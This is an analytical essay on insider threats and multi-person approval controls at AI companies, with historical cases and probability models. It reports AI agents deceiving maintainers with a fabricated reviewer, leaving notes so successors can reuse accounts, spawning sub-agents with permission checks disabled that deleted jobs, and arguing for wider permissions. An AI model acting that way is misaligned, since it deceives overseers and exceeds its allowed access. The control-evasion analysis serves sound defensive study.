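The agent of July 2026 made a much cruder attempt. Its account had no history with the project, its code was malicious from the beginning, and its supporting witness turned up only after somebody had objected, all of which gave a careful reader grounds for suspicion. An agent that spent a year fixing real faults before it proposed anything harmful would be far harder to catch. It would not need to be more eloquent, but it would need to pursue one goal over a long period or leave notes for its successors. In the institute's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts,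 and later agents found and used them.

An AI system can also sustain a long campaign more easily than people can. The XZ Utils attackers spent more than two years on one project. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher who studies supply-chain attacks, told Reuters that autonomous agents could greatly increase the scale of such attempts. The chance of at least one success grows with each project an attacker approaches, just as it does with each repeated request to one person. If agents approached 100 projects and each project independently had a 95% chance of refusing, at least one would almost certainly accept.

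### What one refusal can prove

Human review stopped the malicious change to myNetwork, even though the AI agent lied fluently and invented a witness. This disproves the claim that people always give in to a persuasive machine, but one case shows very little about how often they resist. The outcome would not be surprising even if reviewers caught only one such attempt in five.

The institute searched the transcripts of all 122 runs, so at least the result does not come from selective reporting. Public accounts of attacks on maintainers tend to overstate how well people defend themselves, because successful attacks often go unnoticed. If another maintainer had accepted malicious code from one of these agents, the institute would probably have found it.

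Who deserves the credit is less clear. The maintainer made the decision, but only after Demir had explained what was wrong with the code. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, and nobody has established whether they would have spotted the problem alone. If not, the project was safe only because Demir, a student, happened to be looking for something to put on his résumé that week.

The circumstances also favoured refusal. Neither Demir nor the maintainer had asked for the change or was waiting for it, so they lost almost nothing by turning it down, whereas an engineer usually wants their own agent's work finished. Demir also had time to run a test, and his objection stayed on a public page where the person who would decide could see it. Most companies keep their code private, so an outsider could not warn them about a malicious change.

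## What if the person with access is the threat?

The maintainer of myNetwork and the student who spotted the malicious code both wanted to keep it out. A company cannot assume the same of everyone who can approve a change or copy a model. Overseers need some access to the system, and anyone with access can misuse it. Each overseer a company adds may catch a danger that the others missed, but could also do harm.

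Outside auditors are a clear example of this problem. A developer can keep a model's weights private and let auditors query it over the internet. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue that this is not enough for a good audit, because auditors who see only a model's answers can't reliably find its faults and can barely study its inner workings. Auditors who have the weights can audit the model properly, but they can also leak it.

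*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of harm that an insider at an AI company could do: copying the weights, using the model for an attack, and sabotaging research, for example by corrupting the data that will train the next model. Access to the model makes such a person more dangerous, because some employees work with versions that have no safety filters, and employees usually get the newest model first. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

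### How insiders differ

Paul Martin used to head the British government's agency for protective security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". They describe known cases by five main characteristics:

- Intent: whether the insider knows that the action is illicit and could do harm.
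- Outside influence: whether the insider acts alone, or someone else directs, manipulates or coerces them.
- Concealment: how well the insider hides what they do.
- Timing: whether the insider became inclined to do harm before or after joining.
- Access: how much the insider can reach without having to obtain more.

Insiders are most dangerous when a capable outsider recruits and directs them. *I'm Sorry Dave* gives a hostile state as the example, and a later journal version, Martin and Mercer's *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025), adds organised crime groups. The outsider provides money and expertise to someone who already has access, knowledge of the organisation's security, and sometimes authority over colleagues. Access also tends to grow, because people who change jobs within a company often keep their old permissions, which specialists call privilege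 creep, and some insiders deliberately collect more.

Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their employers after joining. This limits what vetting can reveal, because a background check cannot detect an intention that the applicant has not yet formed. If 8 of every 10 future insiders were loyal on their first day, a check that detected every hostile applicant would still stop only 2 of the 10. Vetting might do a little better by screening for weaknesses, such as heavy debts, that an adversary could exploit later. But the known warning signs, such as narcissism and psychopathy, are associated with only a slightly higher risk.

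However, investigators have records only of the insiders they found. Someone who arrives with a plan and training in deception is probably harder to catch than an employee who becomes resentful after ten years, so infiltrators may be more common than the records suggest. Martin and Mercer don't put a number on "most", and they call the evidence on insider risk flimsy. Even so, when Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities*, the leaders' priorities included vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. It was not among the ten they rated most important.

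### The chance that somebody turns

Suppose *n* people can each do serious harm alone, and each independently turns against the company with probability *q*. The chance that nobody turns is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one insider is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 0.001, or one person in a thousand, the chance rises quickly with the number of people:

| People with access | Chance of at least one insider |
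|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

The value of *q* is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. It must also refer to a specific period of time. If one person in a thousand turns each year, the chance that at least one of 100 people does so within five years is about 39%. *q* also varies from person to person. An intelligence service will look for the person with debts or a grievance, and will try harder as the model becomes more valuable.

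The formula leaves out people who do harm without turning, such as the Uber contractor who eventually accepted an attacker's login request. If each person has a 1% chance of turning or falling for a trick, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 people will do so. An insider who tries to do harm may also fail. If the company stops half of these insiders, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds falls from 9.5% to 4.9%. The formula also applies only if each person can act alone, which two-person control is supposed to prevent.

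People do not always turn against their employer independently, either. A round of redundancies can embitter a whole team, and one recruiter may approach several colleagues. If malicious insiders tend to come in groups, the formula overestimates the chance that a company has any. But a company that has one is more likely to have several, who could then approve one another's requests.

A very large number of people can have some kind of sensitive access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 about 50,000 people who rated or tested Anthropic's models for outside vendors used them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. If one person in 100,000 would exploit such a gap, the chance that at least one of the 50,000 would do so is 39%.

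*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog post, recounts that Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. These people could only talk to the models, not copy their weights, and Anthropic argues that a weapon would take weeks of sustained help. But the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so nobody received a warning during those eleven months.

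### A spy in counterintelligence

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent much of his career in counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies. In 1979 he began selling secrets to Soviet military intelligence, and he spied for Moscow on and off until his arrest in February 2001, receiving more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds. As far as anyone knows, he was not a spy when the FBI hired him, so better vetting then would probably have found nothing.

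The FBI's checks on serving employees failed. The bureau never gave Hanssen a polygraph test in 25 years, so he did not have to worry about even that unreliable check. He searched its case database for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. The system recorded these searches, but nobody reviewed the records. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that he suspected Hanssen of spying, but the supervisor did not pursue it.

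When the FBI did look for the source of its losses, it spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for a file that included a recording of Hanssen's voice. An AI company that logs every access to its weights could repeat the FBI's mistake if nobody reads the logs, or if the people who read them never suspect a trusted colleague.

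### Leaks by approved recipients

In February 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA, which it planned to release gradually to researchers and partners. A week later, the model appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral also leaked. Volkov and colleagues cite reports that Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies and that an employee of one of them published it.

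Both companies controlled who received the model, but had no effective control over what recipients did with their copies. Mistral was in the weaker position because the leaker worked for another company, so Mistral's security depended on how well that company chose and supervised its staff.

Neither leak is known to have caused serious harm, and LLaMA's led to a lot of new work on open models. Volkov and colleagues mention speculation that one of the leaks was intentional, to help a company avoid accountability. The cases still show that a mistake about whom to trust with weights is permanent, because although a company can cancel a login, it can't recall a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded. Neither leak came from an audit, but an auditor who held the weights could leak them in the same way.

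### Recruits from North Korea

Remote hiring has made infiltration much easier, because a spy no longer has to turn up for work in person every day under a false identity. In July 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff to resist social engineering, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant had used a stolen American identity and a stock photograph altered with AI, and had passed a background check and four video interviews.

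The background check failed because it examined the wrong person. The identity belonged to a real American with a clean record, and the company had not confirmed that the person on the screen was that American. Monitoring worked better. The new employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm, and staff cut off the laptop the same day. The company said it lost no data. A recruit who did honest work for six months before trying anything would have been harder to notice.

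KnowBe4 was one of many targets. In July 2025, a court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans work at 309 American companies under stolen identities. She kept the companies' laptops in her home so that the workers, who logged in from abroad, seemed to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million. Most of these workers seem to want wages for their government more than secrets, but some have stolen data and demanded money for it. Those hired for a salary can also receive other orders later.

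### A contractor's access to Mythos

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to only a few partners in April 2026 because it judged that wide access would help attackers. Members of a private online forum were using the model the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one of them was a contractor for an outside vendor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used this member's credentials to access the model and then used it regularly, though reportedly not for hacking. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's systems.

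Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes what appears to be the same case in more detail. According to rud.is's summary, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody accessed the weights or customers' data.

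Anthropic could respond quickly once it found out, but finding out took far longer. These contractors also fit Martin and Mercer's observation that insiders often exceed the access their job gives them. They had a legitimate reason to be on the platform, and a flaw in it let them reach a model that Anthropic meant to keep from them.

### What developers say they can stop

Delaney and colleagues write that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those who work with a state's intelligence service. Their footnote cites only one developer, Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had designed its ASL-3 protections for the weights of its most capable models to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, as well as "unsophisticated insiders". Sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers were out of scope,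 because stopping them would take more investment in security than the company had yet made.

Anthropic calls an insider "sophisticated" if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them, even if they have no special skill or cunning. It therefore promises the least protection against theft by the employees who could most easily steal the weights.

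Until May 2025, the only insiders the exclusion explicitly covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, Anthropic amended a footnote to broaden the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, in what it describes as a minor revision (Anthropic, 2026). It also released its first models under these protections that month.

Anthropic still treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope in August 2026 and, according to rud.is, added that no leading AI developer could yet stop them. Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' defences, so its claim about them is at best an informed guess. Delaney and colleagues also quote OpenAI's safety framework, which says that safeguards need to withstand malicious actors both inside and outside the company. This requirement does not show that OpenAI has met it.

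Although these insiders are out of scope, several of the ten controls Anthropic lists would hinder a lone thief. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, and privileged users of Anthropic's cloud systems must log in again every hour. The weights take up several terabytes, so limits on outgoing data make copying them slow and easier to notice. It is much less clear how well the controls would work against an employee who knows them well and has help from a foreign intelligence service. According to rud.is, Anthropic has blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls and does not say which six.

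Some of this secrecy is justified. Delaney and colleagues themselves recommend that developers describe their insider defences to regulators in confidence, since a public account could help a thief. The public therefore has to judge these defences mostly by the limitations that developers admit.

### When the insider makes the rules

Most controls on employees depend on somebody above them. A manager approves an unusual request, and the security team reports to an executive. A senior person who wants to do harm may not need to break any rule. They can exempt a project from logging, reduce the number of approvals it needs, reassign a colleague who objects, or rewrite the policy to permit what they plan to do. Staff who would refuse a stranger may also obey their own chief executive, much as the nurses in Hofling's study obeyed a caller who said he was a doctor.

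A harmful exception to oversight can be hard to spot because harmless ones are common. In February 2026, Anthropic had an automated supervisor checking samples of what its coding agents did for more than 90% of its employees. A small minority had opted out, some because they worked with users' data and needed privacy protections that the supervisor could not yet provide. A dishonest executive could give the same sensible reason for opting out.

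Insiders can get this power from technical access as well as from rank. An engineer who maintains the approval software may be able to approve a request in someone else's name, or delete the record of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers restrict and monitor insiders, including the chief executive and the "most privileged technical employees", so that none of them can get round the rules on how staff may use the models.

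The recommendation applies once AI can greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic addresses it to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. It does plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour. These logs would deter an executive only if that executive could neither switch them off nor choose who investigates the findings.

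People outside the chain of command can supply some of the missing independence. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that is separate from its management. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Employees can also report suspected violations of the safety policy under rules against retaliation, and Anthropic published an expanded version of those rules in March 2026. These arrangements may expose a pattern of bad decisions, but they work too slowly to stop an administrator who copies the weights overnight. Preventing that would mean taking away administrator powers that the company may need in an emergency.

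### The AI system as an insider

Martin and Mercer point out that their definition of an insider still works if "entity" replaces "person". An AI agent has legitimate access to a company's systems, and people there trust it with work. It may have a hidden fault when it is deployed, like the models researchers have trained to start misbehaving on a certain date. It may also change later, after an attacker plants instructions or well-meaning staff rewrite its prompts too many times. An agent could even cause its own privilege creep by telling a manager it needs wider permissions to finish a task.

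In early 2025, Martin and Mercer could cite few examples, mostly from laboratories, and they doubted that any involved deceit in the human sense. The agent that attacked myNetwork the following year is a stronger example, regardless of its intentions. Companies and regulators have begun to treat AI systems as potential insider threats. Anthropic's plan for central logs includes AI systems among the insiders to watch, and Delaney and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists sabotage and self-copying by models among insider threats.

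Some deterrents that work on people, such as the risk of losing a career or going to prison, don't apply to an AI system. But a developer can test a model thousands of times before giving it access, which nobody can do with a job applicant. A model that detects the test may still behave better than it would once it has access.

Unlike a thousand employees, who each have their own reasons for staying loyal, a thousand copies of one model also share the same weights. If a flaw in those weights makes the model act against the company in some situation, every copy in that situation may do so at once.

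Agents can also inherit an employee's exemption from monitoring. In an incident Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, an employee whose AI use was not logged or automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion brought the agents to Anthropic's attention, rud.is reports. Anthropic thinks the deletion was accidental and that the agent meant to remove no jobs except its own, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

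## Does requiring two or more people solve the problem?

Under two-person control, an employee cannot copy model weights alone, because sensitive acts require two authorised people. Companies that extend the rule to more people call it multi-party authorisation.

Adding people can help or harm security, depending on what each of them can do alone. If any one of five administrators can release the weights, an attacker needs to win over only one of them, but if release requires two to agree, the attacker must win over two.

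### From bank safes to missile silos

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history published by the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, describes the rule being used to protect money a century before the Cold War, when writers on security often say it began. In 1855, gold worth £12,000 travelled from London towards Paris in safes that each had two locks with different keys. The railway company kept the keys at its offices so that nobody could open a safe on the train. The locks worked as intended, but a thief got in with help from railway staff because the company had not looked after the keys. One employee gave him a wax impression of one key, and he copied the other after finding it in an unlocked cupboard in Folkestone.

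Banks developed the rule further, partly to defend themselves against customers who claimed something had vanished from a safe-deposit box. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised having two people present whenever a vault was opened or closed. By 1914, at least one company required both its own key and the customer's to open a box.

The oldest military document Pedersen found is President Kennedy's June 1962 memorandum on locks for nuclear weapons held by NATO forces. In an attached paper, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, put protection against "an individual psychotic" first among the aims of the locks. On some early locks, one man set half of the code and another set the rest. Pedersen suspects that other industries copied the banks, but found no document to prove it.

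The US Air Force now marks the places where people work on nuclear weapons as "no-lone zones", which nobody may enter alone. Each of the two people must have passed a reliability programme, completed safety training and been assigned to the task. Each must also understand the work and be able to quickly detect an incorrect or unlawful act by the other. Pedersen did not find this last requirement in an earlier naval report. It matters because someone who does not understand the work can watch sabotage without recognising it.

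Even two competent and loyal people can give in to the same threat. In 1983, an employee at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport told robbers which two guards had the vault's combination, of which each knew only a part. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both guards and left with three tons of gold. In 2004, criminals in Northern Ireland seized relatives of two bank officials who held keys to a vault in Belfast, and the officials helped them take £26.5 million. Two-person control made both robberies harder to organise, but it could not stop robbers who knew whom to threaten.

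### How AI companies apply the rule

In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for two-person control over every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most advanced models. An engineer who needs to repair a fault on a server that runs such a model would go through these steps:

1. The engineer starts with no standing access to the server.
2. The engineer asks for access and gives a business reason.
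3. A colleague approves or refuses the request.
4. If the colleague approves, the access expires after a limited time.

Each step guards against a different risk. Because the engineer has no standing access, a thief who steals their password when no access has been approved cannot use it to reach the server. The stated reason gives the colleague something to check. The time limit keeps the engineer from accumulating old permissions, the privilege creep that Martin and Mercer found among insiders. Anthropic wrote that large technology companies already worked this way and that even small AI developers could. It also suggested that governments should require AI companies that want public contracts to follow the practice.

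This arrangement is weaker than a no-lone zone because the engineer's colleague approves access and then returns to other things, whereas the Air Force requires the second person to stay and watch the work. An engineer with a good reason to spend two hours on the server could spend ten minutes of that time on something else, and none of the four steps would stop them. Preventing that requires either a second approval for the dangerous act itself, such as copying a file of weights, or someone to watch the session.

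Anthropic has since put part of the plan into effect. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL3 Protections* listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. By February 2026, according to Anthropic, the rule also covered "other sensitive resources", though the company redacted some details. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives "multi-party approval" as an example of the access controls that protect its unreleased weights, alongside encryption and detailed logging. It does not specify how many people must approve or whether every route to the weights requires approval. In these descriptions, neither company says how often approvers refuse requests, which is the figure an outsider would most need to judge whether approval is more than a formality.

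Anthropic does not treat a second person's approval as a sufficient defence against insiders. Its protections are not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", who include the employees whose requests a colleague has to approve and any employees with persistent access to systems that process the weights. The 2023 design would give nobody persistent access, but Anthropic does not state how many of its employees have it.

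### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person requirement for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a railway station with a set of photographs. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

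EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider a second check disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are the most obvious users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

The word "separately" is well chosen, because a second person who merely countersigns adds little. But an explanatory passage in the Act allows one of the two to be the system's operator, and suggests that an automatic record of both checks could be enough. The two people may also find the same cases hard. A face recognition system searches many photographs for the one most like the face in front of the camera, so a false match will usually show someone who looks very similar, and if it deceives one reviewer it may well deceive the other.

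### The chance that both reviewers miss

Suppose an action takes effect only if two reviewers approve it, and each reviewer misses a dangerous action with probability *p*. If their misses are independent, so that knowing one reviewer missed the danger would not change your estimate of whether the other did, both will miss it with probability *p*², which is 1% when *p* is 10%.

Reviewers of the same action are rarely independent. They may have had the same training, read the same misleading description or worked through the same long afternoon. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that with probability *b* the two succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they act independently. Both then miss with probability

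*bp* + (1 − *b*)*p*².

With *p* at 10% and *b* at 20%, this comes to 2.8%, nearly three times the figure for independent reviewers. More reviewers help very little if they all share the same weakness:

| Reviewers who must all approve | All miss, if independent | All miss, if *b* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

The last column never falls below *bp*, or 2%, however many reviewers a company adds. Making the reviewers less alike works better than adding more. If the company halves *b* to 10%, two reviewers will both miss 1.9% of the time, slightly less often than three reviewers with the original overlap.

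Requiring two or more reviewers doesn't help much if each one catches very little. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands planted in their approval prompts. Two independent reviewers with that miss rate would both miss a dangerous command about 75% of the time, and ten would all miss it about 23% of the time. Ten reviewers would also get in the way of ordinary work. If each independently refused 3% of harmless actions, about 26% of harmless actions would be refused by at least one reviewer. A company with inattentive reviewers should improve their working conditions before hiring more.

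### Correlated failure in real data

Anthropic's experiment with the testers also provides a rare measurement of whether two checks tend to miss the same commands. Of the 1,053 planted commands, the testers missed 910 and the automated classifier missed 116. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands (1,053 × 910/1,053 × 116/1,053). They both missed 110. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

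The ten extra misses matter because they were commands that the classifier had also let through, where a second check is most needed. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it let through. Using their overall catch rate of 13.6% to estimate their value as a backup would therefore overstate it by more than a factor of two.

The most likely explanation is that some commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and software. This kind of correlation persists even if reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose two reviewers each miss 2% of the obvious dangers and 18% of the subtle ones, and there are equally many of both. Each reviewer misses 10% overall. But 1.6% of all dangers get past both reviewers, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent, because most of their shared misses are subtle dangers. An attacker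 who knows this will use only subtle attacks, and 3.2% of those will get past both reviewers.

The study paired a person with a machine. Two engineers from the same team, who learned the same habits and read the same prompt, probably make more of the same mistakes than that pair did. If so, having one engineer check another's work, which is the easiest two-person rule for most companies to adopt, gives less protection than the *p*² formula suggests.

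### The chance of two insiders

Two-person control should work better against disloyalty than against carelessness, because disloyalty is much rarer. Suppose again that *n* people have access and each independently turns against the company with probability *q*. The chance that at least two of them turn is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ − *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The last term removes the cases in which exactly one person turns. With *q* at one in a thousand, the results are:

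| People with access | At least one insider | At least two insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 26.4% |

In a group of 100 people, requiring two insiders instead of one cuts the risk to about a twentieth. The two insiders must also find each other, which is dangerous because a loyal colleague may report an approach. An outside recruiter removes that difficulty by introducing them.

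The same recruiter also makes it more likely that there are two insiders to introduce. When two events are each unlikely, even a slight correlation greatly raises the chance that both happen. If two particular employees turn independently, the probability that both do is *q*², or one in a million. If *b* is only 5%, the earlier formula gives about one in 20,000, fifty times as high.

A shared grievance can make both people disloyal, just as a shared recruiter can. In June 1984 the Indian government attacked Sikh separatists in Operation Blue Star. That October, two of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards shot her. The second bodyguard did not protect her from the first because the operation had turned both against her. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* criticises the failure to remove Sikh bodyguards from her personal security after the operation. Removing people because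 of their religion would wrong the loyal majority, and a company could not run on that principle. But a company can avoid choosing both approvers from a team whose members have just learned they are losing their jobs.

### Can extra guards make a place less safe?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned that this could make the sites less secure. He described three ways extra protection can backfire: shared causes of failure, shirking and overconfidence.

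He illustrated shared causes with aircraft engines, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A spare engine can keep an aircraft flying when another fails, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft, and each added engine increases that risk. Boeing used calculations of this kind when it gave its 777 two engines instead of three or more. Adding a guard carries a similar risk, because the new guard may be working for the attackers.

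That argument is strong against adding people who can do harm by themselves. It is much weaker against adding a required approver, who can refuse a request but cannot grant one alone. Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, pointed out in his 2004 reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, that a small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, while a larger one can keep two or more people wherever a single insider could cause a catastrophe. One traitor also matters less in a larger force. If one of five guards joins three attackers, the remaining four are in serious trouble, but if one of twenty does, the other nineteen should still win.

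Shirking means that people take less care because they expect someone else to check. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, applied the idea to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. It crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspected that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault, but they might have missed it too.

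How much damage shirking does depends on how quickly each person's effort declines as the group grows. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes another 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard multiplies everybody's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If the guards otherwise act independently, the chance that at least one of them does the job is:

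| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under all three assumptions, even Sagan's pessimistic one. They differ on the effect of a third guard and any added after that. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption is right, and proposed collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. An AI company could run a similar exercise much more cheaply by planting dangerous requests and varying the number of approvers.

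Sagan's example of overconfidence was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. A joint in one of its booster rockets had two rubber seals, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers feared that cold weather would stiffen the first seal. The booster manufacturer's managers initially supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold weakened both seals. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a colleague will review a change may submit it without checking it fully, while the colleague may assume that the engineer tested it.

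In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guarded site. Infiltrators among the new guards eventually made security worse, particularly when supervision did not grow with the guard force. Shirking wasted effort and made the damage from infiltrators worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the site more exposed to the other problems. The simulation was built on Sagan's own assumptions, so it shows that his argument is consistent but not that real guards behave this way. Ghaffarzadegan also cites Yellman, a critic who thought Sagan had overstated the drawbacks of redundancy.

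### Approval given on trust

An insider doesn't need an accomplice if an honest colleague approves requests without reading them. The group of 100 people has a 9.5% chance of including an insider. If colleagues approved that insider's request as often as Anthropic's testers approved planted commands, the chance of a successful attack would be 9.5% × 86.4%, or about 8.2%. The company would believe it had reduced its risk to 0.5%, the figure for two insiders, when the risk had only fallen from 9.5% to about 8.2%.

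Colleagues have understandable reasons to approve a request without checking it. They know the person asking, they want their own requests approved promptly later, and a refusal can feel like an accusation. In 2009 a US Defense Science Board task force considered a two-person rule for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to Pedersen, it saw the rule as a possible defence against insiders, but warned that using it to monitor staff would lower morale by treating everyone "as a suspect".

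Two people who work closely together may also agree to ignore the rule. In 2013 the US Air Force punished four officers from two missile crews. Each crew had two officers, who spent 24 hours underground with the launch keys for nuclear missiles. One could sleep during the shift, but only if the blast door to their post was shut, because a sleeping officer cannot stop an intruder or keep watch on a colleague. CBS News' *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules* reports that both crews left the door open while one officer slept. One crew did so for a food delivery, according to Starr (2013), in *Missile doors left open while Air Force nuclear officer slept*.

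One of the officers admitted doing the same thing before without being caught, and officials said other violations had gone undetected. These officers worked under some of the strictest rules anywhere and had passed the kind of screening that AI companies are only beginning to consider. They were also bored and unhappy, and the force had wider problems. Associated Press (2013) listed complaints about poor leadership and dead-end careers, and reported that commanders had judged 19 crew members temporarily unfit for duty that April.

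The lapses show that the second person in a pair can join the first in breaking the rule. In one crew, rank undermined the pair's independence. The junior officer first denied the violation, then confessed and said that her commander had encouraged her to lie. Nobody gained unauthorised access, however, and an intruder would have had to pass armed patrols, cameras and a guarded lift before reaching the door, so the lapses are not evidence that two-person control over the missiles failed.

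A maintenance worker exposed that violation after walking in and seeing the open door and the sleeping officer. The worker did not share the crew's routine or answer to its commander, and had nothing to gain from keeping quiet. An AI company can create the same kind of independence by requiring one approval from the team that wants access and another from a security team with a separate manager and no stake in the project's deadline. It can also have a computer choose the approver at random, so that an insider cannot always turn to the same friend.

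A two-person rule is also weaker if an insider who is refused can ask someone else, because it then protects the company only as well as its most lenient approver. Suppose each colleague refuses a suspicious request 80% of the time. An insider who can ask four of them in turn has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of getting approval. The company can prevent this by ending the request at the first refusal or by showing that refusal to the next approver.

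A more demanding remedy is to have the second person repeat the work instead of approving it. Pedersen describes a system built by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, in which two administrators separately make the same change to copies of a computer system. The change takes effect only if the results match. When the researchers asked users to plant a back door of their choice, each did it differently, and the system detected every back door. An administrator who has to repeat a task cannot approve it by reflex. But the method doubles the work, so it best suits rare and critical changes. Two administrators who conspire can also agree to plant the same back door.

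### One argument for two listeners

An AI system that can persuade one approver may be able to persuade the other with the same argument. Suppose an agent's case for wider permissions convinces 30% of the people who read it. Two independent approvers would both accept it 9% of the time. If the approvers share the same reaction to the argument in half of cases and decide independently in the rest, the figure rises to 19.5%. With a sufficiently good argument, they would share the same reaction in nearly every case, and the second approver would add almost no protection.

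Nobody has measured this overlap for trained approvers. The experiments on persuasion tested people one at a time, and the rules of the AI-box games expressly barred the gatekeeper from consulting anyone. Consulting a colleague could make an approver harder to persuade if the colleague is sceptical, or easier if the colleague is already convinced.

Companies can make two approvers less likely to be misled in the same way by controlling what each one sees. One could read the agent's explanation, while the other sees only the proposed action, the original instructions and the relevant test results. The explanation then can't persuade the second approver, but that approver also loses some useful context and will probably refuse more harmless requests.

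The company also has to confirm that the second reviewer exists. A maintainer of myNetwork who just counted favourable reviews would have counted the one from "Lena Brandt", a reviewer the attacking agent had invented. If each approver must use a hardware security key issued to a named employee, an agent cannot add an approval by opening another account.

### Emergencies and missing colleagues

Requiring two approvers delays urgent repairs as well as dangerous acts. If each of two designated approvers is unreachable 10% of the time, at least one will be missing, and approval impossible, 19% of the time. If any two of five people can approve, too few are available only about 0.05% of the time. But five people form ten possible pairs instead of one, and any of those pairs could collude to approve a dangerous act.

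Cryptography can enforce a rule that several people must agree, without trusting a supervisor to check that enough of them have. In 1979 Adi Shamir devised a way to split a secret into shares so that, for example, any eight of twenty shares recover it, but seven reveal nothing. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, uses this method to protect a recovery key for part of the internet's address system. At least five people have to bring their shares together before anyone can use the key, according to Pedersen.

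Giving one person sole control can also cause deadlock. In 2008 Terry Childs, the only administrator with the passwords to San Francisco's computer network, locked the city out for weeks and refused to hand over the passwords even after his arrest. Shared control would have prevented this, provided enough people shared it that the others could act without one who refused.

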